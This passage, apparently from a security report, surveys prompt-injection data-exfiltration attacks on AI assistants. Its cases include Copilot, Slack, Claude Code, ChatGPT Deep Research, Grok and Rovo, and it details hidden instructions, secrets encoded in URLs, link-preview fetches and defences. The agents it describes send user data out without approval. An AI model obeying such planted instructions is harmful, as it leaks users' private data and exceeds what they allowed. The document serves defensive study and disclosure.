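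Vendors can easily repeat this mistake when an attack combines several flaws. Varonis stresses that SearchLeak needed all three of its steps, so fixing any one of them would have stopped it. But the other two would still have worked, and the next attacker would only have had to replace the missing step. ReLeak, for example, used an email in place of the link.

The second route used Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them in OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's cloud storage. The hostile email made Copilot create a file containing a link with confidential data in its address. A Microsoft service later processed the file in the background and contacted that address. In Cato's tests, according to Antipov, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody had opened the file. A CSP could not block the request, because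 browsers enforce CSPs and no browser was involved. Cleaning the displayed answer would not have helped either, because the address was in the file, not in the answer.

The third route used Copilot's code sandbox and needed neither a relay nor an automatic fetch. Copilot can write and run Python programs to answer questions that involve calculation. It runs them in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where programs should not be able to affect anything outside. Microsoft states in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves these sandboxes. Cato broke that isolation and had a program send the data directly to an outside server. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, and its CVSS score is 8.6, which Antipov says was revised from 7.4. Agents that customers build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same code tool, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected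 them. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), which summarises a story from the security news site BleepingComputer, advises developers to note that a documented block on outgoing traffic failed.

Microsoft fixed the sandbox within about seven weeks of Cato's report, and the other two routes in roughly three months or more. All the fixes were on Microsoft's side. When Cato published, it knew of no affected customers or real attacks, and two of the three flaws did not yet have full public records.

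Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in saying this. But the published record supports the claim on at least one point, because Bing was on the list the team published in June 2025 and could still relay stolen data more than a year later.

### What belongs on an allowlist

Developers usually add a site to an image allowlist because it belongs to their company or a partner, but the attacks on Bard and Copilot depended on what the allowed site could do. A site is safe to allow only if none of its services will fetch an address supplied by a stranger or let outsiders collect the requests that arrive. A single service that fails either test defeats the whole allowlist.

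That test is hard for a large company to meet. An allowlist entry that covers every subdomain of Bing or SharePoint includes services that different teams run for different purposes, and the people who maintain the chat window may not know about some of them. Those services also change after the list is written. Varonis advises companies to review their allowlists for any domain that fetches addresses supplied by users. For Microsoft, this would have meant noticing that image search, which fetches such addresses by design, shared a domain with pictures that Copilot needed.

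Attackers have the easier job, because they can read the list and need only one permissive service. Aim Labs described its search through the permitted domains in 2025 as tedious. Antipov reports that, for ReLeak, Cato's researchers directed AI agents that wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. With such agents, working through a long list takes less work for both attackers and the company that owns it.

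The same test applies to the image proxies that Archestra's post recommends. A proxy hides the user's IP address from the site that hosts a picture, but a proxy that will fetch any URL relays whatever data the URL contains, as the one in Teams does. Only the accompanying list of permitted URLs stops the leak.

Relays may also let the company that runs them detect a leak. When Bing or Teams passes on a request, a Microsoft server contacts the attacker's server, so Microsoft could have a log of the full address. If it kept and searched such logs, it is better placed than most vendors to say whether anyone exploited these flaws.

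Microsoft's customers can see much less of this traffic. The Next Web suggests that they watch for unusual requests to Bing's image search. This might have caught SearchLeak, because the victim's browser sent its request to Bing over the customer's own network. Watching their network would not have revealed the attack that used files created by Copilot, because Microsoft's servers stored the file, opened it and contacted the attacker.

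## Link previews, notifications and email

In EchoLeak, the attacker used an image in Copilot's answer to reach the Teams preview service, which acted as a relay. An agent that posts in a messaging app can leak data more directly, because the app fetches URLs that appear in messages, including any that a deceived agent has filled with private data.

A *link preview* is the title, summary and picture that a messaging app shows after fetching a link posted in a chat. Slack calls this *unfurling*.

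### How an app builds a preview

Suppose someone posts a link to a news article in a group chat.

1. The app finds the web address in the message.
2. A machine requests the page at that address, as a browser would if somebody had clicked the link. **Any data in the address leaves at this point.**
3. The machine reads labels in the page's code that give a title, a summary and the address of a picture.
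4. It fetches the picture, and the app shows everything as a small card under the link.

The machine in step 2 may belong to the sender, the recipient or the company that runs the app. Mysk's *Link Previews* (2020) sorted popular iPhone and Android apps by whose machine they used.

| Who requests the page | Apps in 2020 | Main privacy risk for users |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's device | iMessage, Signal, Viber, WhatsApp | The site learns the sender's IP address |
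| Recipient's device | Two apps, names withheld | The site learns the recipient's IP address, even without a tap |
| App company's server | Discord, Facebook Messenger, Google Hangouts, Instagram, LINE, LinkedIn, Slack, Twitter, Zoom and one unnamed app | The company may keep a copy of a private page |
| Nobody | Threema, TikTok, WeChat, and Signal with previews off | None until someone taps the link |

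For apps that show link previews, Mysk preferred generating them on the sender's device, assuming that people trust the links they send. That assumption fails when an agent sends a link on a stranger's instructions, because nobody has vetted the link. The attacker's server also receives the same URL whichever machine requests it.

Which machine fetches the link affects who can notice the leak. A request from an employee's phone or computer may cross a network that the employer monitors, but requests from Slack's servers do not. A Content Security Policy (CSP) also does not apply to requests from Slack's servers.

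One link can cause several requests. When the Mysk researchers sent a link to a 2.6-gigabyte file through Instagram, several of Facebook's servers began downloading it at once and downloaded about 24.7 gigabytes in total. Facebook told the researchers that this was working as intended.

End-to-end encryption is meant to keep messages readable only by the people in the chat, but it doesn't necessarily stop a server from fetching links in them. LINE encrypted its chats this way, but its app opened each message, found any link and passed it to a LINE server to build the preview. After the researchers' report, LINE stopped that server from forwarding users' IP addresses to the linked site, but continued to build previews on the server.

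A link may have been fetched even if no preview card appears. According to Slack's developer guide *Unfurling links in messages*, Slack's servers by default have to fetch every address in a message to find out what kind of content it leads to, before Slack decides whether to show a preview.

### Why there is no tool call to approve

Many products ask for the user's approval before an agent runs a tool, such as one that sends email, and a company can block tools it considers dangerous. Neither safeguard applies to an agent's ordinary chat replies, because the user asked for them.

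OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and talk to through messaging apps, shows how this works. Suppose its owner asks over Telegram for a summary of a web page that contains hidden instructions. The model follows them and ends its summary with a link to the attacker's site, and the link's address contains an access key from earlier in the conversation. OpenClaw sends the summary to Telegram, as it does with every reply to a Telegram message. Its setup page for this connection, *Telegram*, describes the routing as fixed, so that "the model does not pick channels". Telegram then requests the linked page, which puts the key in the attacker's log.

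As with images in a chat window, removing the model's tools would not prevent this leak. The maker of a chat window can fix its own display code, but the developer of an OpenClaw-style agent depends on another company's app. That developer can check the text of each reply before posting it or request that the app not preview the links.

### The early warnings

Rehberger described this risk in 2023, after building a chatbot for Discord. In Embrace The Red's *Don't blindly trust LLM responses. Threats to chatbots*, he argued that developers should treat a model's output as untrusted because other software may act on it. A model could summarise a conversation or search it for passwords and add the result to a link, and the chat app would then send out that data when it fetched the link for a preview.

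Rehberger published server logs from 7 April 2023 that recorded fetches by Discord, Skype, Slack, Telegram, Signal and Microsoft Teams. Most of the addresses led to pages that did not exist, but the server logged the requests anyway. The Telegram and Signal entries show the address growing by a letter or more at a time, which suggests that both apps began fetching while he was still typing.

In August 2024, Rehberger returned to link unfurling in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, published on Embrace The Red, with instructions for fixing the leak in Slack. Willison (2024), in a short note on the post with the same title, called it a vulnerability he "hadn't thought about before", although he had been collecting leaks of this sort for more than a year.

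The day before Willison's note, the security firm PromptArmor published *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, which describes a different leak in Slack. It involved Slack AI, a feature that answers questions by searching a company's Slack messages. The attacker, who needed an account in the same workspace, posted instructions in a public channel with no other members. When a developer asked Slack AI for an access key stored in a private channel, Slack AI retrieved both the key and the attacker's message. It replied with a false error message and a link to log in again, with the key in the link's address.

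**The user had to click that link.** Previews were not involved, and a user who ignored the error lost nothing. Requiring a click still gave little protection, because the link appeared in an answer from the company's own software. Slack AI also cited only the developer's private channel as its source, so nothing in the answer showed that a stranger had contributed to it.

PromptArmor reported the flaw to Slack on 14 August. Five days later Slack called the evidence insufficient and said that any workspace member is meant to be able to search public channels. That is true, but the stolen key was in a private channel. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, took the reply as a sign that Slack did not yet understand the problem. PromptArmor went public on 20 August, and Slack (2024) announced the same day that it had deployed a patch. Slack described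 the attack as phishing that worked only "under very limited and specific circumstances" and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it to reach customer data.

### A private channel that was not private

A 2025 case involved a tool call that looked safe to approve. Anthropic had published example connectors for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to other software. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* shows that the example connector for Slack left link previews on.

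Rehberger showed that the previews could leak data even if the connector could post only in a single private channel. A company might think it safe to approve every post to such a channel in advance, since only colleagues could read the messages. In one demonstration, a programmer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse a source file containing invisible instructions. The agent read the programmer's file of secrets and posted a link containing them to Slack. To preview the link, Slack's servers contacted the attacker's server, which received the secrets. When the link pointed to an image, three different Slack programs fetched it, so the attacker received the data more than once.

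Rehberger reported the flaw on 27 May 2025. Two days later Anthropic archived the connector, though he could not tell whether the report was the reason. Archiving meant Anthropic would not repair it, but people were still downloading it more than 14,000 times a week. Users had to add the two-line code fix themselves.

The flaw is now publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-34072. The US government's record, NVD's *CVE-2025-34072 Detail*, attributes the leak to Slack's preview bots. Rehberger scored its severity at 7.5 out of 10, while VulnCheck's *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling* gives 9.3. VulnCheck assumed that an attacker could also alter and disable connected systems. A link preview only discloses data, so Rehberger's score fits the published attack better.

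### PromptArmor's tests in 2026

By early 2026 many people were talking to agents through messaging apps. In February, PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* described the preview leak again and invited readers to test their own agents. PromptArmor set up a website that recorded each preview request and any data in it. Visitors could claim a logged request and name the agent and app responsible, or report combinations that had not produced a request.

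PromptArmor states in its text that OpenClaw on Telegram is exposed by default, and it published the other results as charts. Two second-hand accounts list the pairings in words. According to Intelligibberish's *Link Previews Are Leaking Your Data to AI Agents Without a Click*, the exposed ones included:

- Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, which accounted for the largest share of the insecure fetches;
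- Discord with OpenClaw, and Discord with BoltBot;
- Slack with the Slack bot of Cursor, a code editor;
- Snapchat with SnapAI.

Rankiteo's *Telegram, Microsoft and Slack* gives two pairings that testers reported as safer, Claude in Slack and OpenClaw on WhatsApp.

These results show that the leak is possible in each exposed pairing, but they don't reliably show which pairing is the most dangerous. The visitors chose what to test, so Teams may have the highest count only because more of them tried it. A report that no request arrived is even weaker evidence, since another version or setting might behave differently.

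The pairings show that exposure depends on both the agent and the app. Cursor's bot was exposed in Slack, but Claude was not. OpenClaw was exposed on Telegram and Discord but apparently not on WhatsApp. A company that has checked its agent in one app therefore has to check it again in any other app it uses.

### Who can turn previews off

The simplest remedy is for the agent's developer to turn off link previews. In Slack, a program can attach two preview settings to each message it posts, one for links to text pages and one for images, video and audio. Turning off the text setting does not affect media. Slack advises setting both to false, which stops its servers from crawling the link. When Rehberger did this for the Anthropic connector, the requests stopped.

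OpenClaw has a similar setting for Telegram, and PromptArmor found that no data reached its test site once previews were off. But a version of OpenClaw's setup page that mentions an April 2026 release still lists previews as on by default, so each owner has to know about the setting and edit a configuration file to turn them off.

A messaging company could change the link preview default for every agent at once, but Slack has not. It still previews links in messages from apps as well as people, though its guide now tells developers to consider turning previews off for text written by a language model. Apostol reports in *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* that PromptArmor holds the messaging platforms largely responsible. In its own post, PromptArmor divides the work more evenly. It asks messaging companies to offer preview settings, including settings for individual channels,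 and asks agent developers to use those settings or let users choose.

Platforms can also turn off link previews more widely. Facebook did so in Messenger and Instagram chats for European users, in an update that Mysk dates to February 2021, because the feature did not comply with European regulations. Turning previews off only for messages from agents would inconvenience users much less, because ordinary conversations would still have them.

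Slack administrators have blunter controls, such as requiring approval for new apps and restricting those that fall short of the company's standards. *Data & security best practices for agentic Slack apps*, a guide by Kemple, a Slack employee, recommends sorting apps by the permissions they request. It puts permission to post messages in the low-risk group that a company can always allow, and does not mention previews. That rating understates the risk for an agent that also reads private data and outside text, because posting a message is enough to send data out.

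**Individual users** can do little in Slack to stop these fetches. Slack's *Share links and set preview preferences* explains how to hide previews or remove one from a message. By the time someone removes a preview, Slack has already fetched the page. Hiding previews is a setting for what one person sees, so a company should not rely on it to stop the fetch.

### Email and notifications

Email programs can also load remote images, which is how marketers' tracking pixels work. In most published AI attacks involving email, such as EchoLeak, the email only carries the attacker's instructions in. In a January 2026 leak from the email app Superhuman, the data was sent out through a Markdown image. Willison covered the leak, and the company has since fixed it.

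Few disclosed cases involve data leaking through an email that an agent wrote. The clearest concerns Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft 365 agent that can read an employee's files and send messages for them. PromptArmor published the attack in May 2026 in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*.

According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asks permission before it sends an email or posts in Teams. PromptArmor found that Cowork sent messages without asking when the recipient was the user, and that users had no setting to change this. Like a post in a private channel, a message sent only to the user can still leak data. Teams and Outlook both load outside images when the user opens a message, and the request for an image can carry data to the server that hosts it.

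In the demonstration, the victim uploaded a *skill*, a file of instructions that teaches an agent how to do a task. Someone had hidden five hostile lines among its 81. The victim then asked Cowork to review the week's work, and the attack ran as follows:

1. Cowork followed the hidden lines and collected download links for the victim's recent files. Microsoft 365 can create links that let anyone who has them download the file without logging in.
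2. Cowork put these links into the addresses of images and sent the images to the victim in a Teams message, without asking.
3. The victim opened the message, Teams loaded the images, and the attacker's server received the links.
4. The attacker could then download the files.

The attacker got a whole document through a short download link. The victim could not have caught this by reviewing Cowork's activity log, which did not show the message's contents even when expanded.

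The attack succeeded in all five trials. PromptArmor first let Cowork choose automatically between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then ran it with Opus 4.7 alone. The more capable model searched more thoroughly and so sent out more documents. Five trials of one scenario cannot establish a general success rate, but they do show that the result was not a single lucky run. Users can also schedule Cowork to repeat a task, as they might for a weekly review. The leak could then recur each week with nobody watching, although the victim would still have to open each message.

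PromptArmor presented this as a risk in the product's design, not as a specific bug. It did not describe a fix by Microsoft, but advised administrators to limit what employees can access and to block downloads from sensitive SharePoint sites. Blocking downloads makes the stolen links useless, but it also prevents employees from printing files on those sites or opening them in Word and Excel. It does not stop the image request, so any text the agent put in an image address would still leak.

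PromptArmor walked through the attack in Teams but only stated that opening such a message in Outlook can also trigger the request, so the published evidence is weaker for email than for chat. It is weaker still for notifications, the alerts that a phone or computer shows when a message arrives. PromptArmor describes the data leaving when the user opens the message and does not establish whether an alert alone would be enough.

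## Pages fetched by the agent itself

In most of the cases so far, a model wrote a web address and other software, such as a browser or a messaging app, fetched it. Many assistants can also open web pages themselves. When a user asks about an article, the model writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and the address to open. A program then requests the page and adds its text to the model's input. That request sends any private data in the address to the site's server.

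An agent fetching a page differs from a browser loading an image in two ways. First, the browser only displays the image, but the agent's model reads the page, so the attacker's server can respond to stolen data with further instructions. Second, the program that fetches the page often runs in the assistant provider's cloud, where neither the user nor the user's employer can monitor it.

### Why local monitoring misses the request

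A company can look for data leaks at the gateway between its offices and the internet, in security software on its employees' computers, and through rules in their browsers. When an employee uses ChatGPT, the company sees only a connection to OpenAI in these places, because the request to the attacker's server starts in OpenAI's data centre and never passes through the employee's computer or the company's network.

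*ShadowLeak*, the security firm Radware's report on an attack against ChatGPT, calls leaks through pages the agent fetches itself *service-side* exfiltration. It contrasts them with EchoLeak, where the victim's browser loaded an image. In a service-side leak, the user has no broken image or odd link to notice. The ReLeak route through files that Copilot created was also service-side.

Who can record or block a request depends on where the fetching program runs. If a coding agent opens pages from a programmer's laptop, the requests cross the employer's network, and the employer can log or block them. With a cloud assistant, only the provider and the attacker can record the full address. The provider may also have a record of what the model read beforehand.

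### The Silent Egress experiment

In a study published in February 2026, Lan and colleagues at eBay measured how often an agent can leak data this way. They built a small assistant around qwen2.5:7b, an open-weight model with about seven billion parameters, and ran everything on their own machines.

Every run tested the implicit prompt injection described earlier, in which hostile instructions reach the model through an automatic page preview. The user asked for a summary of a page, and the model's input also contained a made-up secret. The server collecting the secret recorded each request, so the researchers could count leaks without relying on what the model told the user.

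Lan and colleagues put the instructions in the page's title, description, main text or link text. The assistant reached the page either directly or through a chain of up to three redirects. The instructions were to send the secret either whole or in four pieces, each in a separate request. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

Data leaked in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88% (the paper's abstract gives 89%). When the model had to send the secret whole, 238 of 240 runs leaked. Redirects and the location of the instructions made almost no difference. Splitting the secret reduced the number of leaks to 185 of 240, probably because a small model has trouble keeping track of several steps. A run counted as a leak if any request reached the collecting server, so the 185 may include runs in which only some of the four pieces arrived.

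**In 95% of the successful attacks, the visible answer was harmless.** A safety check that read only the answer, however good, would have missed about 400 of the 423 leaks.

Lan and colleagues also ran the assistant 120 times on harmless pages, and it never contacted the collecting server. They conclude that network requests are a very clean sign of an attack. That holds in their test, where harmless pages gave the assistant no reason to contact that server. In ordinary use, however, a research agent opens many unfamiliar sites for good reasons, and an investigator has to pick out the malicious request from the legitimate ones.

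Splitting a secret across requests makes it harder for a filter to recognise in any one of them. The first request contained sensitive data in 97% of runs when the model sent the secret whole, but in only 26% when it sent the secret in pieces. For split secrets, the paper also reports a figure of 16% for the first three requests taken together. At least one of the two figures for split secrets must be wrong, because under the paper's definition the first three requests include the first, so their figure can't be lower.

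### Which defences stopped the leak

The researchers then tested defences on the simplest version of the attack, with the instructions in the page's main text, no redirects and the secret sent in one piece. Each row of the table covers 30 runs.

| Defence | Model tried to send the secret | Data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 67% | 67% |
| Labels marking outside text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
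| Warning and labels together | 57% | 57% |
| Allowlist of permitted sites | 100% | 0% |
| Block on suspicious-looking addresses | 83% | 0% |
| Filter for words associated with secrets | 23% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

The warning in the system prompt told the model to treat web content as data and never as commands, but the model still leaked the secret in 20 of 30 runs. Labels alone made no difference. With both the warning and the labels, the model leaked the secret in 17 of 30 runs, a drop that could easily be chance.

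The model tried to send the secret every time, and the allowlist blocked every attempt without making the model any better at recognising an attack. The test was easy, though, because the attacker's site was not on the list. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker could go through a permitted site, as researchers did with Bard and Copilot.

The block on suspicious-looking addresses is harder to assess. Its list of suspicious words included one from the address used in the attack, so the rule fitted this attack unusually well. The paper calls this defence "redirect detection" and recommends analysing chains of redirects, but the test of defences involved no redirects.

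The results for the two content filters are odd. According to the paper, each filter blocked finished requests, so the model should not have been able to detect it. Yet the model tried to send the secret in every run without defences and in none with the filter for random-looking text. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided such text because of the monitoring, but they do not explain how it could have detected the monitoring. Until someone repeats the test, these two rows are weak evidence that content filters work. The claim that splitting a secret gets past simple filters is a reasonable inference, but the researchers did not test the filters on split secrets.

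Another option is to ask the user to approve every request. Lan and colleagues reject this because it removes much of the benefit of having an agent, and because most people cannot tell whether a technical-sounding request is legitimate. They propose *taint tracking*, an established technique in software security. The system would mark text from a web page as untrusted, track which of the model's actions that text influenced, and stop or question any tool call that depended on it. They did not build this, and it would be difficult with a language model because any part of the input may influence any part of the output.

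The 88% figure is weak evidence about commercial products. The researchers tested one small model, put the secret directly in its input, gave it minimal standing instructions and spelled out how to call the tool, all of which helped the attacker. On the other hand, the hostile instructions were simple and undisguised, and Lan and colleagues argue that a stronger model might be more vulnerable because it follows instructions and uses tools more reliably, though they did not test this. Their comparison of defences should apply more widely, because an allowlist blocks a request in the same way whichever model wrote it.

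### ShadowLeak and the first fix

Lan and colleagues used a fixed attack, whereas Radware's work on ChatGPT shows what can happen when an attacker adapts to the defences.

ShadowLeak targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends five to 30 minutes reading sources and then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail and other services. In Radware's demonstration, the attacker sent the victim an email with instructions the victim could not see. Another email, from the human resources department, contained an employee's name and home address. When the victim asked for a report on the day's emails, the agent read both messages and opened a URL on the attacker's server that contained the employee's details. It did not ask for confirmation, and nothing appeared on screen.

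Radware's first attempts at the attack used plain instructions, as Lan and colleagues did, and the agent recognised them as malicious and refused. A later version worked every time in repeated tests, though Radware does not say how many it ran. A commercial agent may therefore resist the simple attacks that worked on a small model but still be vulnerable to a persistent attacker.

Following the reports described earlier, OpenAI was already restricting where ChatGPT's answers could load images from. Radware found no comparable restriction on the addresses that the newer Deep Research feature could open.

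Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, and acknowledged it on 3 September. Radware demonstrated the attack only through Gmail, but expected it to work through any connected service that supplies text to the agent, such as calendars, shared documents and team chats.

After ShadowLeak, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses. According to Radware's follow-up report, *ZombieAgent*, ChatGPT would then open an address only exactly as it had received it, even when told to add something. This restriction is sensible because an attacker who writes an address in advance does not yet know the victim's secrets and so cannot include them.

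### Why an unaltered address can still leak

If an agent has several addresses to choose from, its choice can reveal private data even when none of the addresses contains any. The ban was based on the assumption that the data had to be in the address.

An agent can leak information through its choice of page, even when it doesn't alter the page's address. Suppose a weather site has one page for Leeds and another for York, and a user in Leeds asks an agent about Saturday's weather. When the agent opens the Leeds page, the site's owner learns that somebody is interested in Leeds. A check on the address would find nothing wrong, because the owner created both addresses before the user asked the question and the agent used one of them unchanged.

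ZombieAgent exploited this principle. The attacker supplied a set of ready-made addresses on their own server, and the hostile instructions made ChatGPT choose among them based on the victim's data, which OpenAI's rule allowed. Each visit revealed a small amount of data that depended on the number of addresses, and a series of visits could reveal a name or more.

The news article *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* describes the gap as a failure to stop ChatGPT from making very small additions to an address, but Radware says ChatGPT added nothing. If Radware is right, a stricter ban on additions would not have stopped the attack.

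### ZombieAgent and the second fix

Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, a company that handles vulnerability reports for OpenAI. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack within four days, but OpenAI did not fix it until 16 December. Radware made the attack public on 8 January 2026.

As with ShadowLeak, the attack began with an email that ChatGPT read while helping the user, and OpenAI's servers sent out the data. Radware also tried a version that used images in the victim's browser, but found it less reliable and easier to block. By then, the fetching tool was a better way to extract data than the chat window, which had caused most of the earlier leaks.

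Radware also showed how to make the leak continue by using ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries information from one conversation to the next. OpenAI had limited the use of memory together with connected services, but the limits did not cover every combination. If the victim shared a hostile file with ChatGPT once, the file could plant instructions in memory. ChatGPT would then carry out the attacker's task before answering each new message, even in a new chat.

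Another variation stole email addresses from the victim's inbox so that the attacker's server could send the same hostile message to each address. In its announcement, Radware (2026) warned of a "worm-like" campaign, in which the attack would spread from one person to the next inside an organisation. The demonstration shows that this is possible in principle, but the attack would only work on recipients who had also connected ChatGPT to their email and asked it to do something there.

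*ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that, since OpenAI's second fix, ChatGPT may open a link from an email only if the link appears in a well-known public index or the user typed it into the chat. This addresses the weakness that ZombieAgent exploited, because links that an attacker has just invented are unlikely to be in such an index. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* reports that the company has also extended its check for leaks of conversation data to searches and page visits in Deep Research.

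An agent can still leak some data by choosing among the addresses that the rule permits. Embrace The Red suggests also preventing the agent from requesting the same full address repeatedly in one session, or storing the page for a few minutes so that a repeat visit sends no new request. The post presents this as only a partial fix.

Restrictions on fetching have also failed at other companies. In 2026, Willison wrote that he had been impressed by how Anthropic designed Claude's page-fetching tool to prevent such leaks, but that Ayush Paul had found a hole in the design.

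### Copilot, Grok and Rovo in 2026

Researchers found similar leaks in three other companies' assistants during 2026. The table shows where each stood when the researchers made it public.

| Disclosure | Product | What the victim does | Made public | Status at that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | Microsoft Copilot Personal | Clicks a link | January 2026 | Fixed |
| RovoBlast | Atlassian Rovo | Clicks a link | August 2026 | Fixed |
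| CoSnitch | Microsoft Copilot Personal | Clicks a link | 18 August 2026 | Fixed that day |
| Adversa AI's report | xAI's Grok | Asks for a summary of a web page | 20 August 2026 | Not fixed |
| PromptArmor's report | Atlassian Rovo | Uploads a file and asks for help with tickets | August 2026 | Not fixed |

**Reprompt** began with a link to Microsoft's own Copilot site, with the attacker's instructions contained in the link. Varonis later reused this method in SearchLeak. Copilot followed the instructions and opened a page on the attacker's server, with some of the user's data in the address. Each page it received contained the next instruction, to send a different piece of data. In Varonis' demonstration (*Reprompt*, 2026), the server requested the user's local time, location, personal details and last conversation, one after another.

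Nobody could tell from the original link what the attacker would take, because most of the requests came later from the attacker's server. Closing the Copilot tab did not stop the leak. According to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026), Microsoft fixed the flaw in January. It did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for organisations.

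**CoSnitch** attacked the same consumer product in much the same way, but also reached services the user had connected, such as Gmail and Google Drive. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), Copilot could retrieve an email containing a password in plain text, and the demonstration sent an email sender's address to an outside server through Copilot's ordinary page-fetching feature. The attack relied on an undocumented feature, which Varonis learned about when Copilot described it while explaining why such an attack would not work.

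Varonis reported CoSnitch to Microsoft in December 2025, so Microsoft already knew about it when it fixed Reprompt in January. Microsoft did not patch CoSnitch until 18 August. Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone used the attack. It describes the outgoing request as indistinguishable from Copilot's normal traffic. That is fair for a customer but too strong for Microsoft, which can see both the destination and the full address.

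**Grok** could leak data when a user asked it to summarise a hostile web page. Instructions on the page made Grok send information from the user's chats to the attacker, without a click from the user or a warning. The OECD's incident summary, *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), lists names, locations and chat histories among the exposed data. Adversa AI, the security firm that found the flaw, reports in *Grok chat history leak* (2026) that it notified xAI on 3 June. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and did not answer two further messages in August. The attack still worked on 19 August, the day before Adversa AI published its findings.

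Adversa AI recommends putting the controls in the software around the model. For example, the software could show the user the complete address and ask before the agent contacts a new destination. Adversa AI sells a product that does some of this, but the comparison of defences by Lan and colleagues, who were not selling one, supports the same advice.

**Rovo** is Atlassian's assistant in Jira, which companies use to track work, and Confluence, where they keep shared documents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a user who uploads a guide found online and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Hidden instructions in the guide make Rovo add the contents of tickets and documents to a web address on the attacker's site and open that address without asking for approval. A user who returns to the chat later sees only the suggested changes to the tickets.

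The attack worked even if the company had switched off web search for everyone, because that setting removed Rovo's ability to search but not the separate tool that opens a page. An administrator could reasonably have believed that the setting cut Rovo off from the web. The page-opening tool also had no protection against opening an address the agent had composed, so even the rule OpenAI introduced after ShadowLeak would have stopped this form of the attack. PromptArmor adds that Rovo displays Markdown images insecurely.

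PromptArmor reported the flaws to Atlassian on 23 May and received a case number and thanks. It sent follow-up messages for more than two months but got no further reply. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor then published its findings.

Atlassian did fix RovoBlast, a separate flaw that Varonis found. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes how a link could fill Rovo's chat box with an attacker's instructions, and Rovo's research agent could then send company data to outside websites as it browsed. Making such links safe would not have prevented PromptArmor's attack, which started from an uploaded file.

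Varonis advises Atlassian's customers to disconnect services that Rovo does not need, block its access to legal, financial and personnel records, and disable browsing agents that nobody uses. Atlassian does not let customers fully uninstall the assistant.

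## Previews that run code

Rovo and ChatGPT leaked data through page-opening tools that their developers had built and could restrict. A live preview is harder to restrict, because the model writes the program that makes the request.

When a user asks a chat assistant for a mortgage calculator, the model can write a small web page containing a program in JavaScript, the language that browsers run. The chat app then displays a working calculator that the user can type figures into. While the preview is open, the program can make many requests and build each address as it runs, whereas an image tag in an answer can only request the one address that the model wrote. Checking the model's text for suspicious addresses therefore gives little protection, so developers confine the running program instead.

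Chat apps that preview a program written by the model run it in a sandbox. In a browser, the sandbox is usually a frame, a page displayed inside another page, which the browser treats as a separate website with limited permissions. The sandbox has to keep the program from accessing the chat app's own data, such as the cookies that keep the user signed in. It also has to control what the program sends out, because the model may already have copied private details from the conversation into the program.

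TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that ChatGPT's preview sandbox kept previewed pages from reading ChatGPT's cookies and stored data, and asked the user before a page contacted an outside server. OpenAI described the same approach in March 2026 for ChatGPT's apps and for Canvas, a feature in which the model builds working applications.

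Asking the user is a weak safeguard if the request is misleading, as it was in Antigravity. OpenAI also offers a stricter setting that takes the decision away from the user.

### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that turns off or limits features through which a deceived model could send data out. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), it launched on 13 February 2026 for enterprise, education and healthcare plans. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to businesses that manage their own subscriptions.

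The table follows the company's help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*.

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT reads only stored copies of pages |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web; users can still upload and generate them |
| Deep Research and Agent Mode | Off |
| Canvas | Users cannot let its code use the network |
| File downloads | ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse; uploads still work |
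| Connected apps | Personal accounts lose live access and actions that conflict with the setting; in managed workspaces, administrators decide |

These limits cover most of the routes that earlier attacks on ChatGPT used. ShadowLeak, for example, needed Deep Research to open a page on the attacker's server.

In February, OpenAI said the setting was for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most people did not need it. On its help page, OpenAI now recommends it more broadly to people and organisations that handle sensitive data.

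In its announcement, OpenAI says Lockdown Mode "deterministically disables" certain features. On its help page, the company says the mode "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen", and lists enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and newly discovered techniques as remaining risks. Both statements can be true, because turning off a feature reliably stops leaks through that feature but not through routes nobody has thought to turn off. Hostile instructions in an uploaded file can also still reach the model and make its answer wrong.

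Willison (2026) approved of the design because it limits how data can be sent out and does not rely on an AI system to recognise an attack. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. The inference seems fair, since OpenAI would have little reason to turn off Deep Research for cautious users if its ordinary checks were enough.

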